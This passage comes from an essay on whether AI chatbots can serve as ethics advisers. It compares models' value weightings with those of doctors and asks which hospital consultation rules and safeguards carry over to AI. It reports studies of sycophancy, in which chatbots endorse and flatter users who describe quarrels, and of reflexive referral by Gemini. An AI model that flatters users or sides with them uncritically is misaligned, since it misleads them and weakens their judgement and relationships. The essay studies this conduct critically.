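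Twenty-five American doctors answered all 50 cases once, and 12 models answered each case ten times. In 24 cases, no more than 70 percent of the doctors chose the same option. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the cases, and it was no more likely to vary its answer when the doctors disagreed.

Chandak and colleagues then worked out which values lay behind the choices. For each case, they marked whether an option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0), and subtracted the marks of the second option from those of the first. If holding the psychiatric patient violates autonomy and discharging him promotes it, the difference for autonomy is −1 − 1 = −2. They fitted the following formula to each decision-maker's choices, where p is how often he, she or it chose the first option:

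log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × beneficence + w₃ × non-maleficence + w₄ × justice

Each word stands for the difference on that value, and each w is the weight that best explains the choices. Someone who regularly chooses against autonomy gets a low w₁. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

The doctors as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7 percent. Eight of the 12 models differed from the group's overall profile by no more than an individual doctor might. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) were further from the group than 95 percent of the doctors, and gave autonomy only 6 to 13 percent. GPT 5.2 earned full marks from Sokol on settled questions, so a high score on those does not predict what a model will advise on contested ones like these.

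These profiles depend on how people labelled the options. When eight doctors relabelled the cases, they agreed on only 59 percent of the labels. With the new labels, the most important value stayed the same for six of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from American doctors changed much less. The finding that some models differ from American doctors is therefore fairly solid, but a claim that a particular model gives beneficence the most weight would not be.

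The comparison would also look different with doctors from other countries. In the Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*, Isaac Kohane, who worked on the study, describes a wider project that puts such cases to doctors around the world. He says American doctors care much more about autonomy than their peers in East Asia, South America and Central Europe, and that the models on average agree more with doctors around the world than with American ones. A model whose advice is unusual in Boston might therefore seem ordinary in Seoul, but that does not make its advice acceptable in Boston, where law and professional norms give great weight to a patient's refusal.

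Chandak and colleagues worry that if a hospital installs a single model, the same leanings will shape the advice every patient gets. Patients who distrust a doctor's priorities can ask for another doctor. As a group, the models varied about as much as the physicians, but a patient usually gets advice from only one model.

Their other standard, that a model's answers should split in the same proportions as doctors' answers, is harder to accept. A model that recommended treatment to 55 patients and advised 45 identical patients against it would not serve any of them better. Each patient would gain more from hearing that doctors disagree, and why.

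The models did only part of what an ethics facilitator would have done, which is to explain both options and then help the patient decide. On average, their explanations mentioned 86 percent of the values that favoured one option or the other, but gave more space to those behind their own choice. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of the answers still recommended one option. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers told them to act as the patient's doctor, whose job usually includes making a recommendation. The test does not show how they would behave if asked to facilitate.

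The researchers also edited the key sentences of the cases for three models. Rewording them without changing their meaning altered fewer than 9 percent of the recommendations, while reversing their ethical content altered 23 percent. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to ethically relevant changes, which seems true to a degree. But the models kept their recommendation in more than three quarters of the reversed cases, and without doctors' answers to the same cases, it is hard to know whether they should have changed more.

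### Whether people find the advice useful

The best-known comparison between AI and human moral advice used letters to a newspaper column, not hospital cases. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' letters in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had GPT-4 answer 20 of these letters after showing it one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style. They chose letters published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers.

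In autumn 2023, online volunteers, business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy rated advice from GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who had written it. They rated the two about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two answers, they preferred GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The preference was clear only among the online volunteers, who chose GPT-4's answer 59.6 percent of the time. The panel also chose GPT-4's slightly more often, but it was too small to show a real preference either way.

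A second experiment, with 642 online participants, examined how much it matters that people know they are dealing with a machine.

| What participants saw | Chose AI |
|---|---|
| Only the letter | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their authors | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their authors | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the first increase as people losing their distrust once they see how good the advice is. They admit that a change of wording may explain part of it, because those who saw only the letter were asked whom they would want advice from, while the others were asked which answer was more useful. The smaller increase when the authors' names were missing is better evidence, because both groups read the same answers and were asked the same question. It suggests that some people rate advice lower just because a machine wrote it.

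The participants were judging other people's problems and did not have to live with the advice. Nobody consulted the spouse or neighbour whom a letter complained about. Letter-writers tell their own side, as a doctor does when asking for informal advice in a corridor, and neither Appiah nor GPT-4 could ask the other person for theirs. The study therefore resembles a satisfaction survey and has the same weaknesses.

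Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that Appiah attributed the appeal of GPT-4's answers to the AI's persuasiveness and its grasp of a "cultural average". If he is right, readers liked the answers partly because the answers reflected what most people already think. Such answers are helpful to someone who wants to know how others would see their behaviour, but less helpful to a family with an unusual religious view of when to stop treatment, who need an adviser to take that view seriously.

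*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, an earlier working paper from the project, explains that the purpose was not to replace ethics consultants, since most people who face a moral problem never consult one. The hope that AI would fill this gap is reasonable, but to test it, researchers would have to compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no advice, and ask both groups some months later how things had turned out.

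### What short written cases leave out

Chandak and colleagues wrote their cases with no obvious third option and no easy way to postpone the decision, because they needed the choices to be comparable. In Mr Adler's case, however, the best advice was a third option, a two-week trial of treatment, and the consultant found it only because she delayed the decision long enough to phone Ruth. Cases written this way leave out the step in which the consultant was most useful.

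The tests above also leave out the person who requests the consultation. The researcher sets the facts of a written case, whereas a real doctor or relative can tell the adviser only what they believe. A further weakness is that a language model may tend to agree with whoever is asking. None of the tests involved a meeting, an angry relative or a nurse who was afraid to speak, so they offer no evidence about how well AI systems mediate.

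The most recent of these tests used models from around the end of 2025, and newer models have come out since. The newer models would probably do at least as well on settled questions, where little room for improvement remains. There is less reason to expect them to agree on contested questions, because greater ability does not settle how much weight autonomy should have.

Researchers could test a model's fact-finding without involving patients by giving it only what the intensive care doctor said about Mr Adler and letting it question actors playing the people involved, as the ACES tool does with human consultants. The actor playing the family doctor would have the form naming Ruth but would mention it only if asked. A model that told the doctor to check whether Mr Adler had appointed someone would already do better than the consultant in the corridor.

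Hospitals can also run such tests on current cases. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a cancer-care trial in which, before the hospital's tumour board met, researchers gave two language models the information doctors had submitted to it, with the patients' consent. An ethics service could do the same with each new request. It would record the model's advice on the first day, keep it from the consultants, and compare it with what they advised once they had read the record and spoken to everyone. The comparison would show how often the requester's account was enough.

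## Which rules of conduct carry over to an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that answers a person's moral question. It can answer every settled question correctly and still be a bad adviser if it takes one person's word for everything or tells people what to do about matters that someone else should decide. Hospital ethicists have rules of conduct against these faults, but some of the rules depend on things a hospital provides, such as a record to read and relatives to phone. An AI adviser may have neither.

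### The transfer test

Four questions help to decide whether a rule carries over:

- What failure does the rule prevent?
- What does it rely on in the hospital?
- Does an AI adviser have that?
- If not, what is the nearest substitute?

The test guards against copying a rule when an AI adviser lacks what the rule depends on in hospitals. It also guards against dropping a rule because an AI adviser can't follow it in its hospital form, when the failure it is meant to prevent is just as likely. For the five main rules, the answers to the first two questions come from hospital practice.

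| Rule | Failure it prevents | What it relies on in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hear all parties | Advice based on one person's mistaken account | Access to the record, the patient and the relatives |
| Offer the acceptable range, and recommend one option only when the rest are unjustifiable | The adviser's preference replacing the patient's or surrogate's choice | Norms that set the limits |
| Do not impose your own values, and disclose them where they matter | Advice that depends on who is on duty | A consultant who knows her convictions and can hand over the case |
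| Leave the decision with its rightful owner, and refer when necessary | The wrong person deciding | Someone who finds out who the owner is, and colleagues to call |
| Give reasons others can check, and keep confidences | Hidden errors, and people afraid to speak | A written note and a duty of confidentiality |

### Hearing every party

Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot about his father instead of waiting for the hospital's consultant. He types that Mr Adler has spent 15 days on a ventilator, has a poor outlook and always said he would never live on a machine. He adds that his sister lives far away and can't let go. He then asks whether it would be wrong to ask the doctors to stop.

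Daniel believes all of this. A chatbot that answers from his message is in the same position as the consultant in the corridor. A confident "no" would be bad advice for the same reason, because Ruth and the family doctor have the decisive facts. The consultant could at least offer to phone them, but an ordinary chatbot hears only from the person typing. The rule therefore does not carry over in its hospital form, although a chatbot is at least as likely to give bad advice based on one person's account.

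The nearest substitute is a general answer, which ASBH allows a consultant to give when an informal question cannot be avoided. The chatbot can then ask whether Mr Adler ever named someone in writing, what exactly he said about machines and when, and what reason Ruth gives. Daniel may not know, but he can ask Ruth and the ward.

Not every moral question needs this much inquiry. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) imagine a man called Jason who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party and wants to know whether his sister-in-law was right to call it disrespectful. A friend would answer after hearing only Jason's side, and little harm would follow. An AI adviser should ask more questions when the stakes are higher, especially when the decision would be hard to undo.

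Daniel could also type the story again as Ruth would tell it, which might reveal that the answer depends on who is asking. But he would write that she can't let go, because that is all he knows about her reasons. Only Ruth could add the earlier illness and the form, so it would be better to let her write her own account in the same conversation.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model might treat two accounts of a dispute fairly. It covers 60 disputes over things like an overhanging tree or an inheritance. Every prompt contained both sides' full accounts, and only their order and which side was the user's varied. The models could consult a copy of themselves that did not know the user's side, and they mostly accepted the copy's decision. This method can remove favouritism between two accounts,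 but it can't supply a missing one. If only one side had given an account, the copy would have read the same one-sided message as the model.

### How far chatbots take the asker's side

An adviser who hears only one party needs to be more sceptical than usual, but chatbots tend to agree with, flatter or excuse their users. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 percent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person describing a quarrel was in the wrong. Readers had blamed that person in every case, but the models sided with the person 51 percent of the time.

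The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour and the rest to one that disapproved. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

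Neither a neutral tone nor a label identifying the advice as AI-written protected people's judgement. Participants also rated the flattering advice as better and were 13 percent more willing to seek advice there again. A company that trains its models on users' approval therefore has much the same problem as an ethics service whose hospital judges it by satisfaction scores.

These experiments had no neutral version of the chatbot, so they show only the difference between endorsement and disapproval. In the chats about real quarrels, nobody knew whether the participant had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. The imagined quarrels are better evidence on this point, since forum readers had blamed the person whose place the participants took. But the researchers measured what people intended just after reading the advice, not what they later did.

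Newer models still have the problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 quarrels from the forum. Each quarrel had two versions, one from the side of the person readers had cleared and one from the side of the other person, and the chatbot had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault". Most researchers test models through a programming interface, while the public uses a website or app, so Klem and Peters tried both. The table shows how often each chatbot cleared both people.

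| Model | Cleared both sides, programmers' interface | Cleared both sides, consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

In three of the four cases, the consumer version was the more sycophantic one. Klem and Peters could not determine why, but they suspect that companies instruct their consumer versions to be warm.

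They count a model as inconsistent if it clears both sides of a quarrel. This is a little too strict, because some quarrels are nobody's fault and a model that thought so had no other way to say it. But the differences between the model's two versions still hold, because both judged the same quarrels and chose between the same two verdicts.

A chatbot can also flatter users by accepting the way they frame a question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that older models accepted the user's framing in 90 percent of replies, compared with 60 percent for people. A chatbot that accepts "my sister can't let go" as a description of the problem will not revise the question the way the consultant in the Adler case did.

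An adviser still has to be kind. The Stanford group behind these studies devised the best-known test of sycophancy in personal advice, and *FIGS* (2026) criticises it for counting warmth against a reply. Cold replies written to do well on that test passed it, but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. A good consultant would tell Daniel that watching his father on a ventilator must be awful, and still ask him what Ruth says.

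Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that after it changed its training data, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships. Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures for conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The company took these measurements itself, using an automatic classifier that could check whether Claude pushed back but not whether the user's story was true.

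### Offering a range

The rule about the acceptable range carries over more easily, because an adviser can follow it in writing. Models often omit the source of a limit, so a chatbot that excludes an option should ask where the user lives and name the law, code or policy that rules it out.

In everyday life there is often no code to consult. No professional body has issued guidance on T-shirts at children's parties, for example, so the range of acceptable answers is wide. A verdict on such a question usually expresses a preference.

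Ayad and Mitra tested how models respond when asked who is wrong in a quarrel. They started from forum posts about quarrels where no verdict got more than 60 percent of readers' votes, and had a model write 690 similar requests for a judgement. None of the four models tested refused. Three usually discussed the situation without saying who was wrong. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an explicit verdict in about 65 percent of its replies.

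Those models are now old, but their variety shows that a model can discuss a quarrel without judging it. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested, by contrast, nearly always recommended one option. Whether a user gets a range of options or a single recommendation seems to depend heavily on the model and how people set it up.

A single verdict from a model also deserves less confidence than its wording suggests. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four older models 2,939 disputes from a forum, then changed the text without changing the conflict. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within the range of variation from asking the models the same question again. Retelling the events from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent. When the researchers varied the instructions, for example by asking for the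 explanation before the verdict, only about 36 percent of verdicts were the same under all three sets of instructions.

The forum's readers can also vote that they need more information, and the models had the same option. When instructed to pick a label, the models did not use that option reliably. A consultant who had heard only one side would want to give that answer more often than any other.

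Some people just want an opinion, and the ethics service in Aachen gives one when asked. An AI adviser could do the same for small matters if it adds that reasonable people differ and explains why. It should not give an opinion on Daniel's question, because the choice is not his to make.

### Whose values

Human consultants can know their own convictions, warn people about them and hand a case to a colleague. An AI adviser also has leanings, whether or not they count as values. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) points out that when each option in a dilemma is defensible, a stance reflects the priorities of whoever takes it. Chandak and colleagues found that those priorities can be unusual. The model also has no colleague to take over the case.

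A chatbot can describe its own leanings if asked, but the description may be wrong, like any of its outputs. Measuring those leanings is better. A developer could publish a profile like Chandak and colleagues', showing how its model tends to choose when autonomy conflicts with protection from harm, and the chatbot could mention the relevant part when a question depends on it. Such profiles are imprecise, but a family would learn more from one than from no disclosure.

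Another proposal is for the adviser to work from the user's values. Users state their moral principles, and the adviser tells them which action fits those principles best. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other philosophical proposals, then tests language models as moral assistants. It notes that this approach avoids imposing anything on users, but objects that it could become an echo chamber. Supporters of the proposal accept that some principles are inadmissible, and whoever decides which ones takes a moral position, just as a facilitator does in setting the acceptable range.

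Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on when their chatbots should give moral opinions. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deep disagreements. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on subjects such as abortion. If a user asks for its view, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, tells ChatGPT to answer most moral questions by setting out the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but to speak plainly about violations of basic human rights, such as slavery.

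Both companies separate settled questions from contested ones, much as ASBH does, and both rule out flattery. But a consultant can point to a statute or professional code that the family can look up and contest, while a chatbot's training and its maker's rules determine which questions it treats as settled. If a model leans one way on when to stop life support, and that leaning affects which considerations it lists first, Daniel would be better off knowing about the leaning than receiving a polite refusal to give an opinion.

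Written rules also show only what a company intends its AI to do. Klem and Peters tested Claude and ChatGPT in spring 2026, when both companies' rules were public, and the consumer versions still often absolved both sides of a quarrel.

### Leaving the decision with its owner

Developers often describe respect for autonomy as leaving the decision to the user. In the Adler case that would leave it to the wrong person, since Ruth has the authority to decide. A hospital consultant checks who the decision-maker is, but a chatbot interacts only with the user and may assume the decision is his. So the rule carries over, but the AI must first find out whose decision it is. This also matters outside hospitals, such as when someone asks whether to move a parent into a care home or tell a friend's husband about an affair.

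Advice can weaken users' habit of making their own decisions, even when the decision is left to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Participants who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions. By the end they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

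More extreme dependence seems to be rare. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found that a small number undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected rated those conversations favourably at first, so a company that relied on those ratings would not have noticed the problem.

Hospital ethicists also know when to refer a case to someone else. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes an informal experiment in which the bioethicist Craig Klugman gave Google's Gemini a series of simple and complex cases. Gemini recommended an ethics consultation for all of them. This is safe, but if every answer comes with a referral, users can't tell which cases need one. An AI adviser should refer a question when the decision belongs to someone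 else, when a mistake would be irreversible, or when the people involved disagree about the facts. Daniel's question meets all three conditions.

Referral requires someone to refer to, and Jason has no ethics service to call about his sister-in-law. In hospitals, however, an AI adviser could help without doing much moral reasoning, by telling people about the ethics service. Daniel may never have heard of it. The most useful thing a chatbot could have done for him was to suggest asking the ward for a consultation and explain that the consultant would also want to speak to his sister.

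### AI that asks instead of advising

Some philosophers think an AI adviser should help users reason without telling them what to do. In the best-known version, which Galatolo and colleagues discuss, Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant that gives users the considerations they need to reach their own conclusions. Supporters argue that relying on a machine for verdicts could weaken our moral abilities even if the verdicts were right. Galatolo and colleagues like the proposal but complain that Lara and Deckers never specify what kind of reasoning the assistant should produce.

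Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, compared a questioning assistant with three alternatives. They gave four sets of instructions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The six dilemmas included a prenatal diagnosis and whether to report fraud at work, and each conversation had three scripted turns. Coders scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and willingness to challenge. The researchers averaged the scores, then lowered each average according to how uneven the six scores were.

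| Instructions to the model | Average score | After the reduction for unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask probing questions and refuse direct answers | 5.95 | 4.60 |
| Comfort and reassure | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| Analyse costs, benefits and principles | 4.02 | 3.13 |
| Combine all three as the case requires | 5.64 | 5.36 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the combined approach was best overall. But the questioning assistant had the highest average and fell to third only because of the reduction. Someone who thinks a specialised assistant can be good without being balanced could reasonably conclude from the same scores that the questioning assistant was best.

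The experiment doesn't show whether asking questions works. A script played the user, and the principal researcher scored the conversations alone after a joint trial on about a fifth of them. The six qualities describe what a helper does, so scoring them doesn't show whether anyone thought more clearly or chose better afterwards. To learn that, researchers would need to give questions to some real users with real dilemmas and advice to others, and later ask them how things had gone.

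Some participants in moral case deliberation valued it and others left frustrated, which hints at how people might respond to reflecting with a chatbot. Those participants had colleagues to contribute knowledge and objections, while someone alone with a chatbot has only what he already knows, which limits how much reflection can achieve.

The choice of questions also matters. A Socratic assistant might fairly ask Daniel what he means by living on a machine, and that might help him, but asking whether his father had signed a form naming someone to decide would change the case. An AI adviser should probably ask about missing facts first and then about values, and still state a clear rule when one applies. If Daniel proposed to hide the form from the hospital, the adviser should state the rule instead of asking another question.

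### Reasons that others can check

Byrnes and Robinson (2025) make the most developed philosophical case against AI ethics consultants in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*. They have in mind programs that give verdicts, such as METHAD.

Their first objection concerns transparency. One of them was the ethicist in the case of a 17-year-old with HIV who began refusing his medication during a hospital stay for something minor. The refusal distressed the nurses, but so did the idea of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist agreed that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right, but this patient would need two doses a day indefinitely, and the long-term benefit was impossible without his cooperation. With this reasoning, the staff could explain the decision to the family and to colleagues.

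A program could have recommended that the staff respect the refusal. With a transparent design, it might also have shown that it gave autonomy more weight than health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. The staff needed to know why autonomy mattered more in this case than in the similar one, and weights cannot explain that.

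A language model can write that kind of explanation, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that it would be a rationalisation if the hospital had used a different program to reach the verdict. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, and who looks up respectable reasons when someone asks. The reasons may be good, but they aren't why he recommended it.

This objection is strong against joining two programs together. It is weaker, but still applies somewhat, against a single model that sets out its reasons before reaching a conclusion. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), step-by-step reasoning makes models less sycophantic but can also mask the sycophancy that remains, for instance by listing only the advantages of the chosen option.

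The objection also sets a higher standard than a family needs. That the young man would need two forced doses a day is a good reason whoever thought of it, and the nurses could check it against his chart. A colleague can also find out whether the obstetrician's borrowed reasons fit the patient. But checkable reasons don't protect people in close cases, where there are decent arguments on both sides and a hidden motive decides which ones they hear. An AI adviser should therefore also give the best case for the option it did not favour.

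Byrnes and Robinson's second objection is a dilemma about whether clinicians must follow the program. If clinicians may ignore it, they will follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing. If they must follow it, nothing stops them from acting on its mistakes. Employing ethicists to check every recommendation would remove the savings that made the program attractive.

Clinicians find human consultants' advice useful even though, like an AI's, it isn't binding. But Byrnes and Robinson argue that a consultant gives reasons, which puts pressure on a doctor who disagrees to respond to them. They add that a consultant can learn about the case in conversation, whereas a program has only the information the clinician enters.

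Language models weaken the first half of this answer, because they can also give reasons and respond to objections. Non-binding advice can be useful if it includes something the doctor had overlooked, such as the possibility that Mr Adler had appointed someone. Klugman adds a practical concern that clinicians will find an algorithm easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the chart.

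The second half of the answer is still convincing. A conversation with a chatbot draws out more than a form with 20 boxes, but everything in it still comes from one person. Byrnes and Robinson claim only that there should be a presumption against such systems until someone solves these problems. That seems right for a program that issues verdicts to staff, but it is too strong for an adviser that asks questions, explains norms and refers people to the ethics service.

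### Keeping confidences

A chatbot company is not bound by the privacy law and professional code that apply to a hospital consultant reading a patient's record. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs the ethics centre at a Washington hospital, told Kusterbeck that OpenAI saves users' prompts, so a clinician who types in protected health information has in effect shared it with a third party. Leaving out the patient's name may not be enough to meet the clinician's duty.

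This rule conflicts with the first one because good advice depends on details, which can identify people. A doctor who describes Mr Adler as an elderly man on a ventilator protects his privacy but gets only a general answer. The nearest substitute for the consultant's duty of confidentiality would be a system that the hospital controls, where only people allowed to read the chart may read the conversations. Without such a system, staff should keep to general questions, as the curbside rule also recommends.

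Daniel has no such professional duty, and he may tell a chatbot whatever he likes about himself. But he would also be telling it about his father's illness and his sister's state of mind, and neither has agreed to that. A chatbot could at least explain the limits of confidentiality beforehand, as a consultant should, by saying in one sentence who can read the conversation and how long the company keeps it.

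Users may have another reason to want an AI adviser to forget what they have told it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they can draw on a user's earlier conversations. If Daniel had been telling the same chatbot about his quarrels with Ruth for months, he might do better to start a new conversation before asking about their father.

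## Which institutional safeguards carry over to an AI adviser

The consultant who phoned Ruth works inside an institution. A professional body wrote the consultant's standards, colleagues can review her notes, outsiders may sit on her committee, and a family that rejects her view can sometimes go to court. These safeguards matter most when a consultant breaks the rules of conduct or applies them badly, and an AI adviser will sometimes do both. The four questions of the transfer test apply to safeguards as well as rules, but the number of people an AI adviser reaches affects nearly every answer. US hospitals handle an estimated 68,000 ethics consultations a year. *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* (Dutta Roy, 2026) cites OpenAI's October 2025 report that more than a million people a week discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

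### One adviser for everyone

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an ethics committee with a 10 percent chance of being wrong about some question, such as whether doctors may remove a feeding tube. If the committees decide independently, about 100 hospitals will get it wrong, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use one model with the same 10 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of hospitals in error is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

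Even if a single model is wrong only as often as the average committee, using it in every hospital would remove alternatives. When 100 of 1,000 committees are wrong, the other 900 show that a different answer is possible, and a family may be able to move the patient to one of those hospitals. If every hospital gives the same wrong answer, fewer people will notice and no family can avoid it by moving the patient. On contested questions, where no answer is plainly wrong, patients would lose the second opinions and the disagreements within a care team that Chandak and colleagues count as safeguards.

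Human ethics committees are not independent of one another. In 1975, for instance, many would probably have shared the medical profession's objection to removing Karen Quinlan's respirator. Shared standards and a shared exam make consultants more alike, which is partly their purpose. A widely used AI model makes advice more uniform still, because it also repeats habits that nobody chose to standardise.

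The best argument on the other side is that a single AI adviser is easier to audit and correct than many separate consultants. Most American services handle too few cases for anyone to notice a habit such as forgetting to ask about surrogates. Researchers can find such a habit quickly by testing a model on thousands of cases. The developer can then correct it for every user, whereas new standards may never reach some of the consultants who learned the work on their own. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, adds that AI should be compared with the help people would otherwise get. He told the Harvard Gazette that most people have an average doctor, not the best one, and some can't see a doctor at all.

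This argument is strong for settled questions. If a model tells people that a son's word overrides a signed form, everyone can agree on the correction. The argument is much weaker for contested questions, because nobody can say how much weight the model should give autonomy. Chandak and colleagues also doubt how far anyone can steer a model's values on demand, because training produces leanings that are hard to override with instructions. The ability to spread corrections overnight also lets a developer spread new mistakes just as quickly.

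### What a certificate would show

A leading model would probably pass the HEC-C exam, since recent models have earned nearly full marks on ethics questions with agreed answers. But a human candidate also needs experience that someone can attest to, which gives a little assurance that she has sat with a frightened family. A model's pass would show only that it can identify the accepted norm when given the facts.

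The pass would also go out of date sooner. A consultant's knowledge changes little from one month to the next, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the product's name. Chandak and colleagues describe their own profiles of models' values as "version-specific observations". Consumer and programmers' versions of one model can also behave differently, as the tests on quarrels showed. A certificate would therefore have to name the version and settings tested, and lapse when either changed. Examiners could retest a model after every update more easily than they could retest a consultant, but they would need to keep writing new cases, because published ones tend to end up in developers' training data.

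A portfolio of past cases could be better evidence about an AI adviser than about a human consultant. A consultant who assembles her own portfolio can leave out her worst cases. An assessor could avoid this problem with an AI adviser by selecting its conversations at random, as long as the developer does not control the selection.

Observed consultations also carry over well. An assessor could run the same simulated case many times, with small changes. Repetition matters because models can be inconsistent. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* describes how Kohane gave three models the same triage decisions about which of two patients a doctor should see first. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself. Claude made the same choices consistently, but agreed with Kohane less after he gave it examples of his own decisions to follow.

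If a model asked who had the authority to decide in all of 100 simulated consultations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, a human consultant would harm perhaps one family in her career, while a model would fail 3,000 times in 100,000 real conversations.

### Reading the transcripts

Raters could score moral advice from a chatbot much as they score consultation notes. The ECQAT's four elements all apply to a conversation, and a transcript is in one way better evidence than a note. A transcript includes every question the adviser asked, while a consultant writes her note afterwards and may not mention that she forgot to ask something.

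Scoring 1,000 conversations would be manageable, taking one person about 183 hours, or between four and five weeks, at the 11 minutes per record that German raters needed. The scores would have the same weaknesses as scores of notes written by people. Raters would disagree about borderline cases and could not tell whether the user's account was true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a reason for caution about having another model do the scoring. The study had models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions and compared the marks with the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A model that never asks about a surrogate will not penalise another for the same omission.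 A hospital could still use a model to sort conversations if people scored a random sample as a check.

It is harder to decide who may read these conversations. A hospital that runs its own system could store them in the patient's record or the ethics service's files, and staff who already review consultations could review them too. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a trade-press account of a labelling proposal, also describes MEDLOG, a proposed system for logging what a medical AI does together with the full clinical context. With such a log, a reviewer could see that the doctor had left out Ruth's objection.

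With a public chatbot, by contrast, the company holds the transcripts, and an outside reviewer would need access to people's most private troubles. Removing names would not always prevent a family from being identified. Daniel could agree to donate his conversation, but it would be hard to ask Ruth and his father. Donated conversations may also be unrepresentative, since someone ashamed of what the chatbot encouraged is probably less likely to share it. Simulated users are therefore the safer source of evidence, and donated conversations can help check whether the simulations are realistic.

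### The developer's interests and the hospital's

A hospital that employs an ethicist has an interest in freeing beds, cutting costs and avoiding lawsuits. An AI developer gains nothing from switching off Mr Adler's ventilator, so it is more independent than the hospital on that decision. But the developer benefits when people keep using its product, and the advice that brings them back is often flattering.

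Dutta Roy, who works on AI at the health company Kaiser Permanente and writes in a personal capacity, gives an extreme example. Character.ai, a service on which users talk to invented characters, allowed romantic characters, optimised for long sessions and launched without a way to detect a crisis. A 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the characters. Dutta Roy argues that the company made the morally important choices before any conversation began, and that medical ethics, which mostly concerns what happens between a clinician and a consenting patient, did not apply to them. He also cites a survey in which 92.7 percent of young users of AI mental health advice called it helpful, a figure that is compatible with serious harm to a few.

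A developer's concern for its reputation encourages it to build an adviser that refers every question elsewhere and never takes a position, which protects the company more than it helps the user.

The interests of the hospital or insurer that installs a model also affect its advice. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a hypothetical 60-year-old man with back pain. A system set up by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends a scan, while an insurer's system recommends physical therapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so neither would look wrong. An organisation can get this effect without building its own model. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assess one case on behalf of a physician, an insurer or a patient's parents, and its assessment changed depending on whom it represented.

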